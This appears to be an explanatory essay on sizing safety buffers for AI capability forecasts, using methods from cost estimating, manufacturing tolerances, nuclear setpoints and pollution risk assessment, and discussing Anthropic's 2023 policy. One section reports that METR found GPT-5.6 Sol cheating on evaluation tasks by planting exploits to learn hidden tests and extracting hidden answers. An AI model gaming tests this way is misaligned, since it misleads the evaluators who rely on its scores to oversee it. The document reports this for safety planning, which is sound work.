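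The correlation estimates also have to be consistent with each other. If model error has a correlation of 0.9 with both evaluation noise and input uncertainty, the correlation between noise and inputs can't be lower than 0.62. Harris, McRitchie and Smart (2023) warn in *One Number to Correlate Them All* that some simulation software corrects inconsistent values automatically and may change them considerably. A forecast with only three pairs can be corrected by hand.

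### Default values from cost estimating

Analysts who estimate the cost of satellites and weapons have had this problem for decades, with many more pairs. A project with 100 cost elements has 4,950 pairs. *Critical Cost Issues for Ground Systems* (Book, 2004) explains why the costs move together. A technical problem with a radar tends to make the power supply and the platform heavier, and a delay in one part means paying the staff on all the others for longer. Harris and colleagues report that projects of all types run late at least 80% of the time.

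For n elements with equal standard deviations σ and a common correlation ρ, Book gives the variance of the total as nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). If the true correlation is 0.2, an analyst who assumes independence understates the standard deviation of the total by 78% for 100 elements, but by only 15% for three. Ignoring correlation therefore causes a smaller error for a forecaster with three sources of error than for a cost analyst with many elements, though it can still make the buffer a month or two too short.

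Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, traces a popular default correlation of 0.2 to Book. For large projects, the understatement rises steeply until the true correlation reaches about 0.2 and then levels off, so assuming 0.2 avoids the worst of the error. With three sources, the understatement keeps rising substantially, from 15% at a correlation of 0.2 to 29% at 0.5 and 42% at 1, so this reason for choosing 0.2 doesn't carry over to a capability forecast.

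Smart looked for the default correlation with the smallest average error, assuming that every true correlation from 0 to 1 was equally likely. For very large projects, it was 0.25 if he divided the error by the true standard deviation, 0.63 if he divided by the assumed one, and 0.5 if he didn't divide at all. With three equal sources, his formulas give 0.43, 0.56 and 0.50. In the running example, whose margins are unequal, these three values would give buffers of 9.0, 9.5 and 9.2 months, so the choice among them hardly matters.

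US government guidance recommends a lower correlation. The handbook suggests 0.3 when there is no better information, and uses 0.3 for a weak link, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.9 for a strong one. GAO notes that academic papers have proposed 0.25, 0.45 and 0.63, and considers a nominal correlation better than none. Harris and colleagues describe the commercial software SEER, which uses 0.6 by default for hardware and software projects but 0 in its other products.

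SEER's method also shows that a single correlation doesn't fully describe how errors move together. At a setting of 60%, the software gives every element the same random draw in 60% of its simulation runs and separate draws in the rest. In the running example, this gives a buffer of 9.6 months at 95% confidence, the same as the general formula, but 14.3 months at 99%, compared with 13.6 from the formula. Feedback from AI research could have a similar effect, because it would matter most in the fastest scenarios and very little in slow ones, so a developer that plans at 99% should treat the formula's buffer as a minimum.

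None of these defaults comes from AI forecasts, but they are more defensible than assuming zero correlation, because evaluation noise, inputs and model error share identifiable causes. A developer with no estimates of its own could reasonably plan on a common correlation of 0.3, which gives a buffer of 8.4 months, and check the plan at a more cautious 0.5, which gives 9.2 months.

### A rule for unknown dependence

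The general formula requires a correlation for each pair of errors, and the errors must jointly follow bell curves. A developer that can establish neither can use the *union bound*. Under this basic rule of probability, the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related.

The total error can exceed the sum of the margins only if at least one error exceeds its own margin. With three 95% margins, the chance of that could be as high as 3 × 5% = 15%, so adding them guarantees only 85% coverage when the dependence is unknown. To guarantee 95%, the developer has to use stricter margins:

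1. Divide the 5% chance of failure equally among the three sources, which leaves 1.67% for each.
2. Restate each margin at 98.33% confidence. On a bell curve the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.128, so margins of 3, 2 and 6 months become 3.88, 2.59 and 7.76.
3. Add them, which gives 14.2 months.

Two refinements shorten the buffer slightly. Allowing a failure chance of 2.9% for model error, 1.3% for evaluation noise and 0.8% for input uncertainty reduces it to 13.9 months, because tightening the largest margin adds the most time. Adding the three expected tail losses, which are the average errors in the worst 5% of cases, gives 13.8 months. This also holds however the errors depend on each other, but the developer must know the shape of each error's distribution beyond its 95th percentile.

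The guarantee depends on the margins being accurate. If extreme model errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, and the 98.33% margin for model error is really 10 months, the rule requires a buffer of 16.5 months. The rule relies heavily on estimates of these extreme errors, where forecasters have the weakest evidence.

In the running example, a 14.2-month buffer means that work should have started 6 months ago. Since the developer can't start before today, it would have to delay the model by about 6 months. If the true common correlation were 0.5 and the errors followed bell curves, the buffer would have 99.4% coverage. By the cost rule from the project-planning studies, a buffer that large makes sense only if a month without safeguards is about 180 times as bad as starting a month early.

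For most thresholds, the union bound's extra 3.2 months over plain addition are not worthwhile. They protect against unusual patterns of dependence, and a developer would do better to spend the effort on improving its estimate of model error. A threshold for biological weapons may justify the longer buffer if the safeguards are cheap to keep running once built. For other thresholds, the union bound is useful as a ceiling. If the developer trusts its three margins, uncertainty about how the errors move together cannot justify a buffer longer than 14.2 months.

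### Negative correlation

A negative correlation makes the buffer shorter than pooling does. With −0.3 between every pair, the running example needs only 5.2 months.

Negative correlations do occur in cost estimating. A manufacturer's learning curve starts from the cost of the first unit and falls as production grows. If an analyst fits the whole curve to one set of data, an estimate of the first unit's cost that is too high usually goes with a curve that falls too steeply, and the errors partly cancel for later units. According to the handbook, an analyst who still puts uncertainty on both the first unit's cost and the slope should give them a strong negative correlation, because leaving it out may overstate the uncertainty. A capability forecast starts from the newest model, at the other end of the fitted line, so errors in the line's level and slope add to each other.

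Some errors in a forecast could still be negatively linked. If a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, moving machines from experiments to training speeds up the growth of training compute and may slow progress in algorithms. But if the developer gets more machines than planned, both speed up.

If a developer assumes a correlation of −0.3 when the true value is 0.3, its 5.2-month buffer is too short and gives only 85% coverage. Before using a negative value, it should name the mechanism behind it, explain why that mechanism will still operate over the forecast period, and show the effect in its own data. Otherwise, it should use zero or a positive default for that pair.

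## Separating persistent bias from random error

The formulas for independent and correlated errors both assume that each error averages zero. A bias persists in one direction, so the developer has to correct the forecast for it or add it to the buffer.

Suppose the test in the running example understates the model's capability by half a doubling, so the crossing comes 2 months early even without random error. Pooling these 2 months as a fourth margin gives a buffer of √(7² + 2²) = 7.3 months, only 0.3 months longer than before. But the bias uses up 2 months of that buffer every time, and the remaining 5.3 months give 89% coverage against the random errors. Keeping 95% coverage requires adding the 2 months to the original buffer, for a total of 7 + 2 = 9 months.

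The developer can also correct the forecast by moving the crossing date from 12 months away to 10 and keeping the 7-month buffer. The start date is one month ago either way, but a correction is better when the size of the bias is known, because people also use the crossing date to plan training runs and releases.

Often the developer knows the size of the bias only roughly. Suppose it estimates the bias at 2 months, with a 95% margin of 1 month, and the error in that estimate is random and independent of the others. It can then correct the forecast by 2 months and pool the 1-month margin with the other errors, and the pooling lengthens the buffer by less than 0.1 months. If it knows only that the understatement is no more than 2 months, it should add the full 2 months rather than pool them.

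### The mixed rule

In a factory, the equivalent of persistent bias is a machine whose average output is off the design size. This can happen because tools wear down. Some operators also deliberately leave extra metal on a part because they can rework a part with too much metal but have to scrap one with too little. In Scholz's example of a hole and a fastener, extra metal makes the hole too small and the fastener too large, so the two shifts add up instead of cancelling.

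Mansoor proposed a rule for this in 1963, and Greenwood and Chase developed it further in 1987. In Scholz's version, each tolerance T has to cover both a shift and the random variation around it, and η (eta) is the share of T that the shift can take up.

1. Limit the shift in each source to ηT, which leaves (1 − η)T for random variation.
2. Add the shifts, as if all of them went in the harmful direction.
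3. Pool the random parts by root sum square.
4. Add the two results.

For margins in months, this gives

buffer = (η₁T₁ + … + ηₙTₙ) + √((1 − η₁)²T₁² + … + (1 − ηₙ)²Tₙ²)

If every source has the same share, the formula becomes

buffer = η × (sum of the margins) + (1 − η) × (pooled margins)

The buffer equals the pooled margin when the shift's share of each margin is 0, and the sum of the margins when it is 1. In the running example, a share of one quarter gives a buffer of 0.25 × 11 + 0.75 × 7 = 8 months, exactly what a developer who starts today has. If all three shifts are at their limits and bring the crossing forward, this buffer has 95% coverage, compared with 91% for a 7-month buffer. If there are no shifts, the 8-month buffer has about 99.4% coverage.

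The share of bias can differ between margins. If a developer thinks that 2 of the 6 months of model error are bias and everything else is random, the buffer is 2 + √(3² + 2² + 4²) = 7.4 months. The table shows how the buffer changes when the developer reclassifies one month of a single margin as bias.

| Margin that contains 1 month of bias | Buffer |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 months |
| Model error (6 months) | 7.2 |
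| Evaluation noise (3 months) | 7.6 |
| Input uncertainty (2 months) | 7.8 |

Reclassifying a month of margin from random error to bias increases the total buffer most when the month comes from the smallest margin. Pooling shrinks the contribution of small margins the most, so taking a month out of one reduces the pooled part only slightly, while adding a full month to the unpooled part. It is therefore worth searching carefully for small biases, though not for small random errors.

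The rule assumes that the original margin was wide enough for both the shift and the random variation. Scholz points out that if the random variation doesn't shrink to make room for the shift, the tolerance has to grow. Forecasters will usually need this larger tolerance, because a margin calculated from METR's confidence interval covers only random error, and any bias has to be added to it. If the example's margins cover only random error, and the shifts are as large as before, the buffer is 2.75 + 7 = 9.75 months rather than 8.

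Greenwood and Chase called inflation factors, the other common remedy for shifts, a "Band-Aid." An inflation factor allows for more random variation, which can still cancel between parts, but a shift affects every assembly the same way.

### Bias shared by a whole project

In a long chain, most of the buffer covers bias, because shifts add in full while random errors partly cancel. With 16 equal margins of T, pooling gives a buffer of 4T. If a quarter of each margin is shift, the mixed rule gives 7T, of which 4T comes from the shifts.

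In *Schedule and cost buffer sizing*, Leach (2003) defines bias as the tendency of projects to overrun their estimates. The standard advice is to size a buffer from estimates of how much each task could vary, but Leach argues that project planners also have to allow for bias.

Trietsch's *The effect of systemic errors on optimal project buffers* (2005) starts from the strange result that, if task errors are independent, very long projects need almost no buffer relative to their length. For the chains of 5-day tasks in the project-planning section, the pooled buffer is 25% of the planned length for 16 tasks, 12.5% for 64 and 3% for 1,024. But if every task takes 20% longer than planned, the 64-task chain overruns by 64 days, and its pooled buffer is only 40 days. Trietsch showed that when managers want high reliability, the buffer can't fall below a certain fraction of the planned length,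 and past projects show what that fraction is.

Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, model each task's duration as the task's own random duration multiplied by a factor that the whole project shares. They tested this on two groups of real projects with recorded estimates and actual times. For nine projects, they calculated due dates that each project would have a 90% chance of meeting if task durations were independent and the estimates unbiased. Eight of the nine would have been late, mainly because the estimates were consistently too optimistic. When they instead estimated each project's shared factor from the other eight projects, eight of the nine would have met their due dates.

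Consistent optimism was less of a problem in the second group of five projects. Two of them took far less time than predicted under the independence assumption and one took far more, all three outside the central 98% of the predicted range. A planner can use past records to correct for optimism, because its direction is known, but can't tell from them whether the next project will run fast or slow, so the buffer has to be longer. Fourteen projects are a small sample, though, and Trietsch and Baker were testing their own method.

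### Safety settings in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers also add some errors and pool others. A *setpoint* is the instrument reading at which a safety system acts automatically, for example by shutting down the reactor. Engineers place it short of the limit used in the plant's safety analysis, so that the system acts in time even if the instrument is wrong. This margin serves the same purpose as a timing buffer.

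The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a 2018 industry standard, ANSI/ISA 67.04.01, for calculating this distance. According to the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), analysts who follow the standard first express the random errors at the same number of standard deviations, then combine them. They may add errors that are dependent, not random, or not bell-shaped. The total is the combined random error plus the nonrandom errors, as in the mixed rule.

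The standard is stricter than the running example in how it sizes each random error. An analyst's estimate has to cover the error with 95% probability, and the analyst has to be 95% confident that it does, given the available data. A forecaster who calculated a standard deviation from only ten past errors would have to multiply it by 2.9 instead of 1.645. When there isn't enough data for a statistical estimate, the analyst sets a bound, records the reasons for it and treats it as a 95% term. Model error in a capability forecast would usually need this kind of bound.

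The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft published for comment, would have allowed root sum square only for errors that are independent and follow, or fall within, a bell curve. It would have added drift, the gradual change in an instrument between calibrations, directly over successive periods. If an instrument can drift 1% in six months, the draft's allowance for a year is 1% + 1% = 2%, not √(1² + 1²) = 1.4%. The draft was not the commission's final position, and the 2021 guide notes that NRC staff and industry had long discussed which method to use.

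An error in the estimated doubling time accumulates with each doubling, as drift does over time. If a developer's estimate of 4 months is two thirds of a month too long, that error repeats in each of the three remaining doublings, and capability crosses the threshold 2 months earlier than forecast. Pooling the three errors as if they were independent would give only 1.2 months, which is right only if the pace varies at random from one doubling to the next.

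*Calculation of Instrument Loop Errors in Special Safety Systems of CANDU Reactors* (Russomanno, Basu and Rennick) describes how engineers at two Canadian stations used calibration records to separate bias from random error. For each instrument, they treated the average drift as bias and the spread around it as random error. They added the biases and pooled the random errors. They multiplied the standard deviations by 1.645 when errors were dangerous in only one direction, as the running example does. The bias was negligible for most instruments, but for one it was about a third as large as the random error.

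Russomanno and colleagues also recommended that technicians calibrate the instruments so that any remaining error is on the safe side. A forecaster can similarly use the higher of two defensible readings of a model's ability, provided it records the choice.

### How to sort an error

Two questions are enough to classify most forecast errors. Would more runs of the same test shrink the error? Is its direction known?

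If more runs would shrink an error, it is random, and the developer can pool it after allowing for any correlation. Otherwise, it is a persistent bias. If the direction of the bias is known, the developer should correct for the part it can measure and add an allowance for the rest. If the direction is unknown, the treatment depends on how many forecasts share the error.

| Error | Would more runs shrink it? | Direction known? |
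|---|---|---|
| Luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts | Yes, if they include new tasks | No |
| Tests that don't draw out a model's full ability | No | Yes, early crossing |
| Improvements after the test | No | Yes, early crossing |
| An old test result treated as current | No | Yes, early crossing |
| Distortion from noise in human completion times | No | Yes, late crossing |
| Choice of trend | No | Usually not |

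A narrow confidence interval doesn't mean that a result is unbiased. Repeating a biased test a thousand times reduces the random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

A developer can offset biases in opposite directions if it knows their sizes. In METR's reanalysis, correcting for noise in human times delayed the crossing by 1.7 to 2.9 months. If the developer's test also understates its model by 2 months, correcting for both would move the crossing to between 0.3 months earlier and 0.9 months later than first forecast. The developer should have equally good evidence for both biases, since overestimating the delay would make the buffer too short.

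### Tests that understate what a model can do

Evaluators rarely get the best possible performance out of a model. Better prompts, tools or further training may let it complete tasks it failed in the test. If time horizons double every 4 months, a set-up that lengthens the measured horizon by 25%, 50% or 100% brings the crossing forward by 1.3, 2.3 or 4 months, respectively.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on METR's two testing systems were 1.7 months apart, which gives some idea of the scale of the bias, though part of that difference may be noise. The other model tested, o3, did better on the system where Sonnet 4.5 did worse, so a developer with only one system can't assume that it suits every model.

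A developer can measure the shortfall by testing the same model twice, once with its standard set-up and once after a serious effort to improve the result. The ratio of the two measured horizons gives the correction. This correction is probably too small, because someone else may find a still better method. But picking the higher of two noisy results slightly overstates the model's horizon, because the choice depends partly on luck. The developer can avoid this by rerunning the better set-up and using only the new results.

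If the test understates every model by the same proportion, the trend keeps its slope and only the current level is wrong. An understatement that grows over time causes a larger forecast error because it also flattens the trend, as a single unlucky score does. Suppose the test was accurate 16 months ago but now understates the newest model by half a doubling. The doubling time then looks like 4.6 months instead of 4, and the forecast crossing is 16 months away instead of 12. This 4-month error is twice what the understated current level would cause alone.

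The Frontier Model Forum's "buffer room" allows for gains that users find after a release. A developer can estimate these gains by retesting an older model with today's tools. If the model's horizon was 320 minutes at release and is 400 minutes a year later, the gain is a third of a doubling, or 1.3 months. The developer should add a similar allowance to the forecast for its next model, unless it already tests new models with tools that good.

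If a developer tests every three months, its newest result is on average a month and a half old. If a forecaster counts from today, the forecast will be too late by the result's age. Counting from the date when the model reached the measured level, as the forecast formula requires, removes the whole bias. Adding a fixed three months to the buffer instead would overcorrect on most days.

### Three scores for one model

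The largest bias in a test result can come from the rule for scoring it. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had often cheated on the tasks. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what was in a hidden test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated.

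METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways. The table compares the results with the running example's threshold of about 43 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | Position relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 1.9 doublings below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 0.7 doublings above |
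| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | at least 2.7 doublings above |

At 4 months per doubling, the first two results are about 10.6 months apart, and the first and third are at least 18 months apart. Under the standard rule, the example's crossing would be 7.7 months away, but under the other rules it has already happened.

More runs would narrow the interval around each of the three results but wouldn't make them agree, because they come from different rules applied to the same attempts. Under the standard rule, METR's 95% interval is 5 to 40 hours, or a noise margin of 5 months. The choice of rule moves the result by 10.6 months, about twice that margin, but this figure is itself very uncertain. Discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks, and the interval around the 71-hour result runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three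 results a robust measurement.

The direction of the bias is partly known. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them all as successes probably overstates it. Discarding the attempts gives a figure in between, which could be too high or too low. For example, if the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do, discarding those attempts leaves the easier tasks and makes the model look too capable.

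A developer could learn more by changing the test than by repeating it. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often models cheat. The developer could close the loopholes, tell the model plainly not to use them, and count how many of the same tasks it then solves.

The right scoring rule also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is for automating research, a model that copies a hidden answer hasn't done the research. But if it is for cyberattacks, breaking into a protected file may be the ability the developer is worried about, and scoring it as a failure would hide evidence of that ability.

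The buffer can't cover a bias this large. Adding 10.6 months to the example's 7 months gives 17.6, more than twice the 7.7 months that remain under the standard rule. Until the developer settles how to score the attempts, it should plan as if the model may already be over the threshold.

The standard rule of counting cheating as failure can also distort the trend. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the rule lowers their scores the most, and progress looks slower than it is, as in the example of the growing understatement.

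### Biases of unknown direction

The direction of a persistent error is sometimes unknown. For example, a developer may not know whether its benchmark overstates or understates how well models do real work, and it can't find out by repeating the benchmark.

For a single forecast, the developer can treat such a bias as random if it is equally likely to go in either direction. If the bias is always 3 months in size, its standard deviation is also 3 months. Adding it to the running example's other errors raises the total standard deviation from 4.26 months to √(4.26² + 3²) = 5.2 months, and the buffer from 7 months to 8.6. Treating the 3 months as a 95% margin and pooling it with the 7-month buffer would give 7.6 months, which is too short.

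The calculation changes when several forecasts share the bias. Scholz makes this point about factories, where a machine is set once for many parts but each part also varies on its own. If the setting is far off, a large share of the assemblies can keep failing until someone resets the machine.

With the 8.6-month buffer, coverage is 91% if the bias makes crossings earlier than forecast and 99.7% if it makes them later. A developer that uses this buffer for each of ten thresholds would, on average, start too late for about one of them in the first case and almost none in the second. To have 95% coverage even in the first case, it needs a 10-month buffer for each threshold, the same as if it knew that the bias made crossings earlier.

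Several separate biases of unknown direction partly offset each other. In a discussion of Mansoor's paper, Desmond suggested pooling the shifts, pooling the random variation and adding the two totals. Mansoor rejected this as too optimistic. Scholz explains why. If every shift can take up the same share of its tolerance, the formula gives the same answer as plain pooling, which makes no allowance for shifts. In the running example, 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 7 is still 7 months.

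The mistake was to shrink the random variation as if every shift were at its limit, when most would be smaller. Scholz's formula leaves the variation at full size, which gives a buffer of 0.25 × 7 + 7 = 8.75 months. If the same shifts were all known to be early, the buffer would be 9.75 months, one month longer than when their directions are unknown. Scholz calls his formula conservative, but it requires the shifts to be independent, which is doubtful when they all come from the same benchmark.

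## Finding caution that has been counted twice

The rules for pooling, correlation and bias assume that the planner starts from a central forecast, with errors that average zero, and adds all the caution afterwards. But forecasts often already include caution. An evaluations team, a forecaster and a manager may each move the date or the buffer towards safety without recording how far. A planner who then adds a full buffer counts the same caution more than once.

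### Where the caution enters

- **The pass mark.** An evaluations team may set the score that signals danger below the level it is really worried about. If the mark is half a doubling below the threshold, the crossing date moves 2 months earlier at the running example's pace.
- **The trend.** A forecaster may project from the fastest credible trend instead of the most likely one.
- **The margins.** A team that has calculated a margin of 2.4 months may report 3.
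- **The total.** A manager may multiply the finished buffer by a safety factor because the capability is dangerous.

Each step is reasonable if nobody else has taken one. Suppose the forecaster in the running example uses a fast trend, which brings the crossing forward by 6 months, the full 95% margin for model error. The planner receives a crossing date 6 months away and doesn't know that the central estimate was 12 months. The table measures all the caution from the central date.

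| What the planner does | Total caution | Start of work | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the central date and pools all three margins | 7 months | 1 month from now | 95% |
| Keeps the fast date and pools only the other two margins | 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 | 1.6 months ago | 98.8% |
| Keeps the fast date and pools all three | 6 + 7 = 13 | 5 months ago | 99.9% |
| Keeps the fast date, pools all three and multiplies by 1.5 | 6 + 10.5 = 16.5 | 8.5 months ago | 99.995% |

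In the third row, the planner sees a 7-month buffer and believes it will be too short once in 20 forecasts. If the errors follow a bell curve, it will actually be too short about once in 900. The total caution in that row is longer than the 11 months from adding every margin. In the last row it is longer than 14.2 months, the most that any pattern of dependence between the three errors could justify.

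The coverage figures in the last two rows depend on the far end of a bell curve, so they are unreliable. The problem is that the developer chose 95% coverage and unknowingly got a different level.

### Caution outside the pool

The second row includes each source of error once, but its total is 2.6 months longer than the first row's. By moving the date, the forecaster treats the model error as certain to reach its 95% margin, which is how the mixed rule treats a known bias. The other two errors then need their own buffer instead of sharing one with the model error.

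The same thing happens with smaller margins. If the evaluations team builds its 3 months into the date, the total is 3 + √(2² + 6²) = 9.3 months. If the 2 months for input uncertainty go into the date, the total is 2 + √(3² + 6²) = 8.7 months.

Adding margins has the same effect, which grows with the number of margins. Four equal 95% margins for independent errors add up to 4 × 1.645 = 6.58 standard deviations of one error. The standard deviation of the total error is only √4 = 2 times as large, so the summed margin is 3.29 standard deviations of the total. On a bell curve, that gives 99.95% coverage, or one failure in 2,000 forecasts instead of one in 20. The table gives the coverage for other cases.

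| Number of equal margins | Each at 80% | Each at 90% | Each at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 93% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 5 | 97% | 99.8% | 99.99% |

Adding margins isn't always excessive, since four margins at 80% confidence add up to a buffer with 95% coverage. It becomes excessive when every team sets its own margin at the confidence level the developer wants for the total. In the running example, margins at 85% confidence would be about 1.9, 1.3 and 3.8 months, which add up to 7 months.

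### Studies of toxic exposure

Scientists who assess the health risks of pollution argued about this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. They estimate a cancer risk by multiplying inputs such as a chemical's concentration, its potency and the number of people exposed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used cautious values for many of these inputs. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so multiplying cautious inputs is equivalent to adding margins.

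Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, uses the term "creeping safety" for the effect of combining cautious inputs. If every input is set at its 95th percentile, the risk estimate will be at a higher percentile. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. Cullen (1994) studied the same gap in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

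The gap affected how much the EPA required companies to clean up. The agency's Superfund programme, which deals with hazardous waste sites, aimed for no more than 5–10% of exposed people to face a risk above the goal. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the EPA then told assessors to use methods that compounded cautious assumptions, so the clean-ups protected people far more than the target required.

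Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, measured the effect of compounded caution at 141 Superfund sites. The EPA's cautious inputs gave risks 27 times as high as average inputs did. Three inputs multiplied together, each set at three times its average, would produce that factor. With average inputs, over 40% of the sites where the EPA required a clean-up would have moved into the range where it had discretion. The factor of 27 doesn't measure the double counting alone, because it compares compounded caution with no deliberate caution. An assessor who wanted the 95th percentile of the total risk would get a figure different from both.

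Multiplying several 95th-percentile inputs gives a cautious estimate, but critics of the EPA sometimes overstated how cautious. *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (Finkel, 1989) describes a claim that multiplying five such inputs gives an estimate with only a 1-in-3-million chance of being too low. That is the chance that all five inputs are too low at once, but the estimate can also be too low because one input is badly wrong and the others are about right. For three inputs that follow lognormal distributions, Finkel calculates that the estimate is at the 99.8th percentile, so it is too low about once in 500 cases.

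Finkel compares this result for three inputs with the critics' figure for five, which exaggerates the difference. For five equally uncertain inputs, the correct figure is about 1 in 8,500, still far from 1 in 3 million. The 99.8% figure also applies only to equally uncertain inputs, and unequal ones give a lower percentage.

Finkel also notes that the errors may share a cause. An assessor who overlooks one route by which a chemical reaches people will underestimate both the average exposure and the number of people exposed. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, adding four 95% margins gives 98% coverage, compared with 99.95% if the errors are independent.

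Finkel is most concerned that caution distorts comparisons between risks. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, a shorter version for general readers, Finkel points out that some worst cases are less plausible than others, so one risk can look larger than another only because its assessor was more cautious.

The same thing can happen with capability thresholds. Suppose a developer expects to cross a hacking threshold in 10 months and a biological one in 12. The safeguards for each need 4 months of work and a 7-month buffer, so the hacking safeguards are due first. If the biology team has already used a fast trend that takes 6 months off its date, its work will appear to be 5 months overdue, compared with 1 month for hacking. Managers who respond by moving staff to the biology safeguards will be helping the less urgent project.

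Finkel adds that caution of this kind can discourage research. If an agency uses only the animal study that gives the highest potency, a company has little reason to pay for another. Similarly, if a forecaster always uses the fastest trend, fitting one more trend can only bring the forecast date forward, so a team that wants to protect its launch date will avoid fitting more.

Managers can't correct for caution they don't know about. *Perils of Prudence* reports that the EPA's administrator and deputies rarely learned the most likely estimate of a risk or the range of plausible ones. Staff usually gave them only the "plausible upper bound". A manager who receives only the fast crossing date is in the same position.

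### The nuclear industry's rule of thumb

British nuclear operators have published practical advice on the problem. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) gives the example of a radiation dose that depends on three uncertain inputs. If an analyst sets each one ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate.

The guide describes an operator that overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep the door locked whenever fuel was there. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened, because the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock.

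The guide recommends using values at about the 95th percentile for two inputs and averages for the rest. This gives 95% coverage for four equal, independent, normally distributed errors, because the two margins add up to 3.29 standard deviations of one error and the total has a standard deviation twice that of one error, which leaves a buffer of 1.645 standard deviations of the total. The rule is less accurate with three unequal errors. In the running example, adding the two largest margins gives 9 months and 98% coverage, while the largest margin alone gives 6 months and 92%. A planner can calculate the pooled buffer directly with a square root, but the rule is a quick way to spot a plan with too many cautious inputs.

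A second example in the guide shows how the wording of an answer can add caution. Assessors asked specialists whether packages of radioactive material would release any of it if the ventilation failed. The specialists replied that they couldn't prove that a release was impossible, so the assessors assumed that it would happen and concluded that the store needed an extra fan with its own power supply. The specialists then did a more detailed calculation and found that no release could reasonably occur.

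AI developers also report the cautious end of a range, as Google did when it found that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching two thresholds. A forecaster who treated that finding as a crossing date of today and then added a full buffer would count the same uncertainty twice.

### Anthropic's 2023 buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) is a useful historical case because the company published both its layers of caution and the reasons for them. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. If tests showed that a model was close to the next level and the safeguards for containing it weren't ready, the company would pause training.

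A model can pass a threshold between two tests, so Anthropic set the tests to trigger early. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the trigger and the real threshold. It also committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

For autonomous abilities, the policy listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert 2 to 8 hours, such as setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal access keys. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because it expected developers could easily improve a 10% success rate. The model triggered the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic chose the 50% mark to "implement" the buffer.

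The sixfold buffer and the test interval don't count the same caution twice, because the interval uses up part of the buffer. A model could be just under the trigger at one test and reach four times the effective compute before the next, which leaves a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5. If effective compute doubles every 4 months, as in the invented figures for input uncertainty, the full buffer is worth 10.3 months, the interval takes up 8 months and 2.3 months remain. In the worst case, errors in the test itself have to fit into those 2.3 months, but the running example allows 3 months for evaluation noise alone. The buffer is therefore less generous than the figure of 6 suggests.

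The buffer and the 50% pass mark are the same caution. Anthropic used the mark to make the test trigger early, so a planner who allowed for both would count that caution twice. Anthropic also chose tasks that were simpler than surviving and spreading in the real world, which also puts the trigger ahead of the danger. The policy includes no estimate of how much of the factor of 6 came from the mark and how much from the easier tasks.

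**One success in ten.** This rule covers a different risk, that the test fails to draw out a model's full ability. It corrects a real bias and belongs in the forecast. It partly overlaps with two other requirements, to use the best available techniques in the test and to raise the computing budget to account for known improvements that the testers had not yet made. A planner who then added "buffer room" for later improvements would be counting some of the same caution a third time.

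The rule also adds some caution because a model can set off the alarm by luck. A model that succeeds on a task in 5% of attempts, half the rate that worried Anthropic, has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If all five tasks were that hard for it and the attempts were independent, it would pass three or more, and so set off the alarm, about 32% of the time. A model with a 10% success rate would do so 77% of the time.

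Anthropic's policy had a procedure for tests that were too cautious. If a test triggered, the company would investigate whether the buffer was really larger than 6x. If it was, and the model was not close to the next level, the company would write new tests and update the policy before continuing training. This is a good template for an audit because it compares the caution in the test with a stated number and requires a public change when they differ.

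Removing a duplicate buffer only works if someone can measure the one that remains. In an October 2024 review, posted on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't confidently predict a buffer's size with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It also found that some tests had left out basic methods of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. It judged the resulting risk to be low. A buffer written into a policy may therefore provide much less protection than its nominal size suggests, and a planner who removes another buffer as a duplicate could be removing the only one that works.

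### What replaced it

Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) why it dropped the sixfold buffer in version 2.0, from October 2024. It wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict "the precise buffer we should require", and that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious compared with the real threshold. It replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

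Anthropic also decided that the autonomous abilities in its 2023 tests did not require the stronger safeguards at the levels it had first considered, and it made them a checkpoint that prompted more testing. For that threshold at least, the early alarm was set to warn of a danger that the company later judged to be further away.

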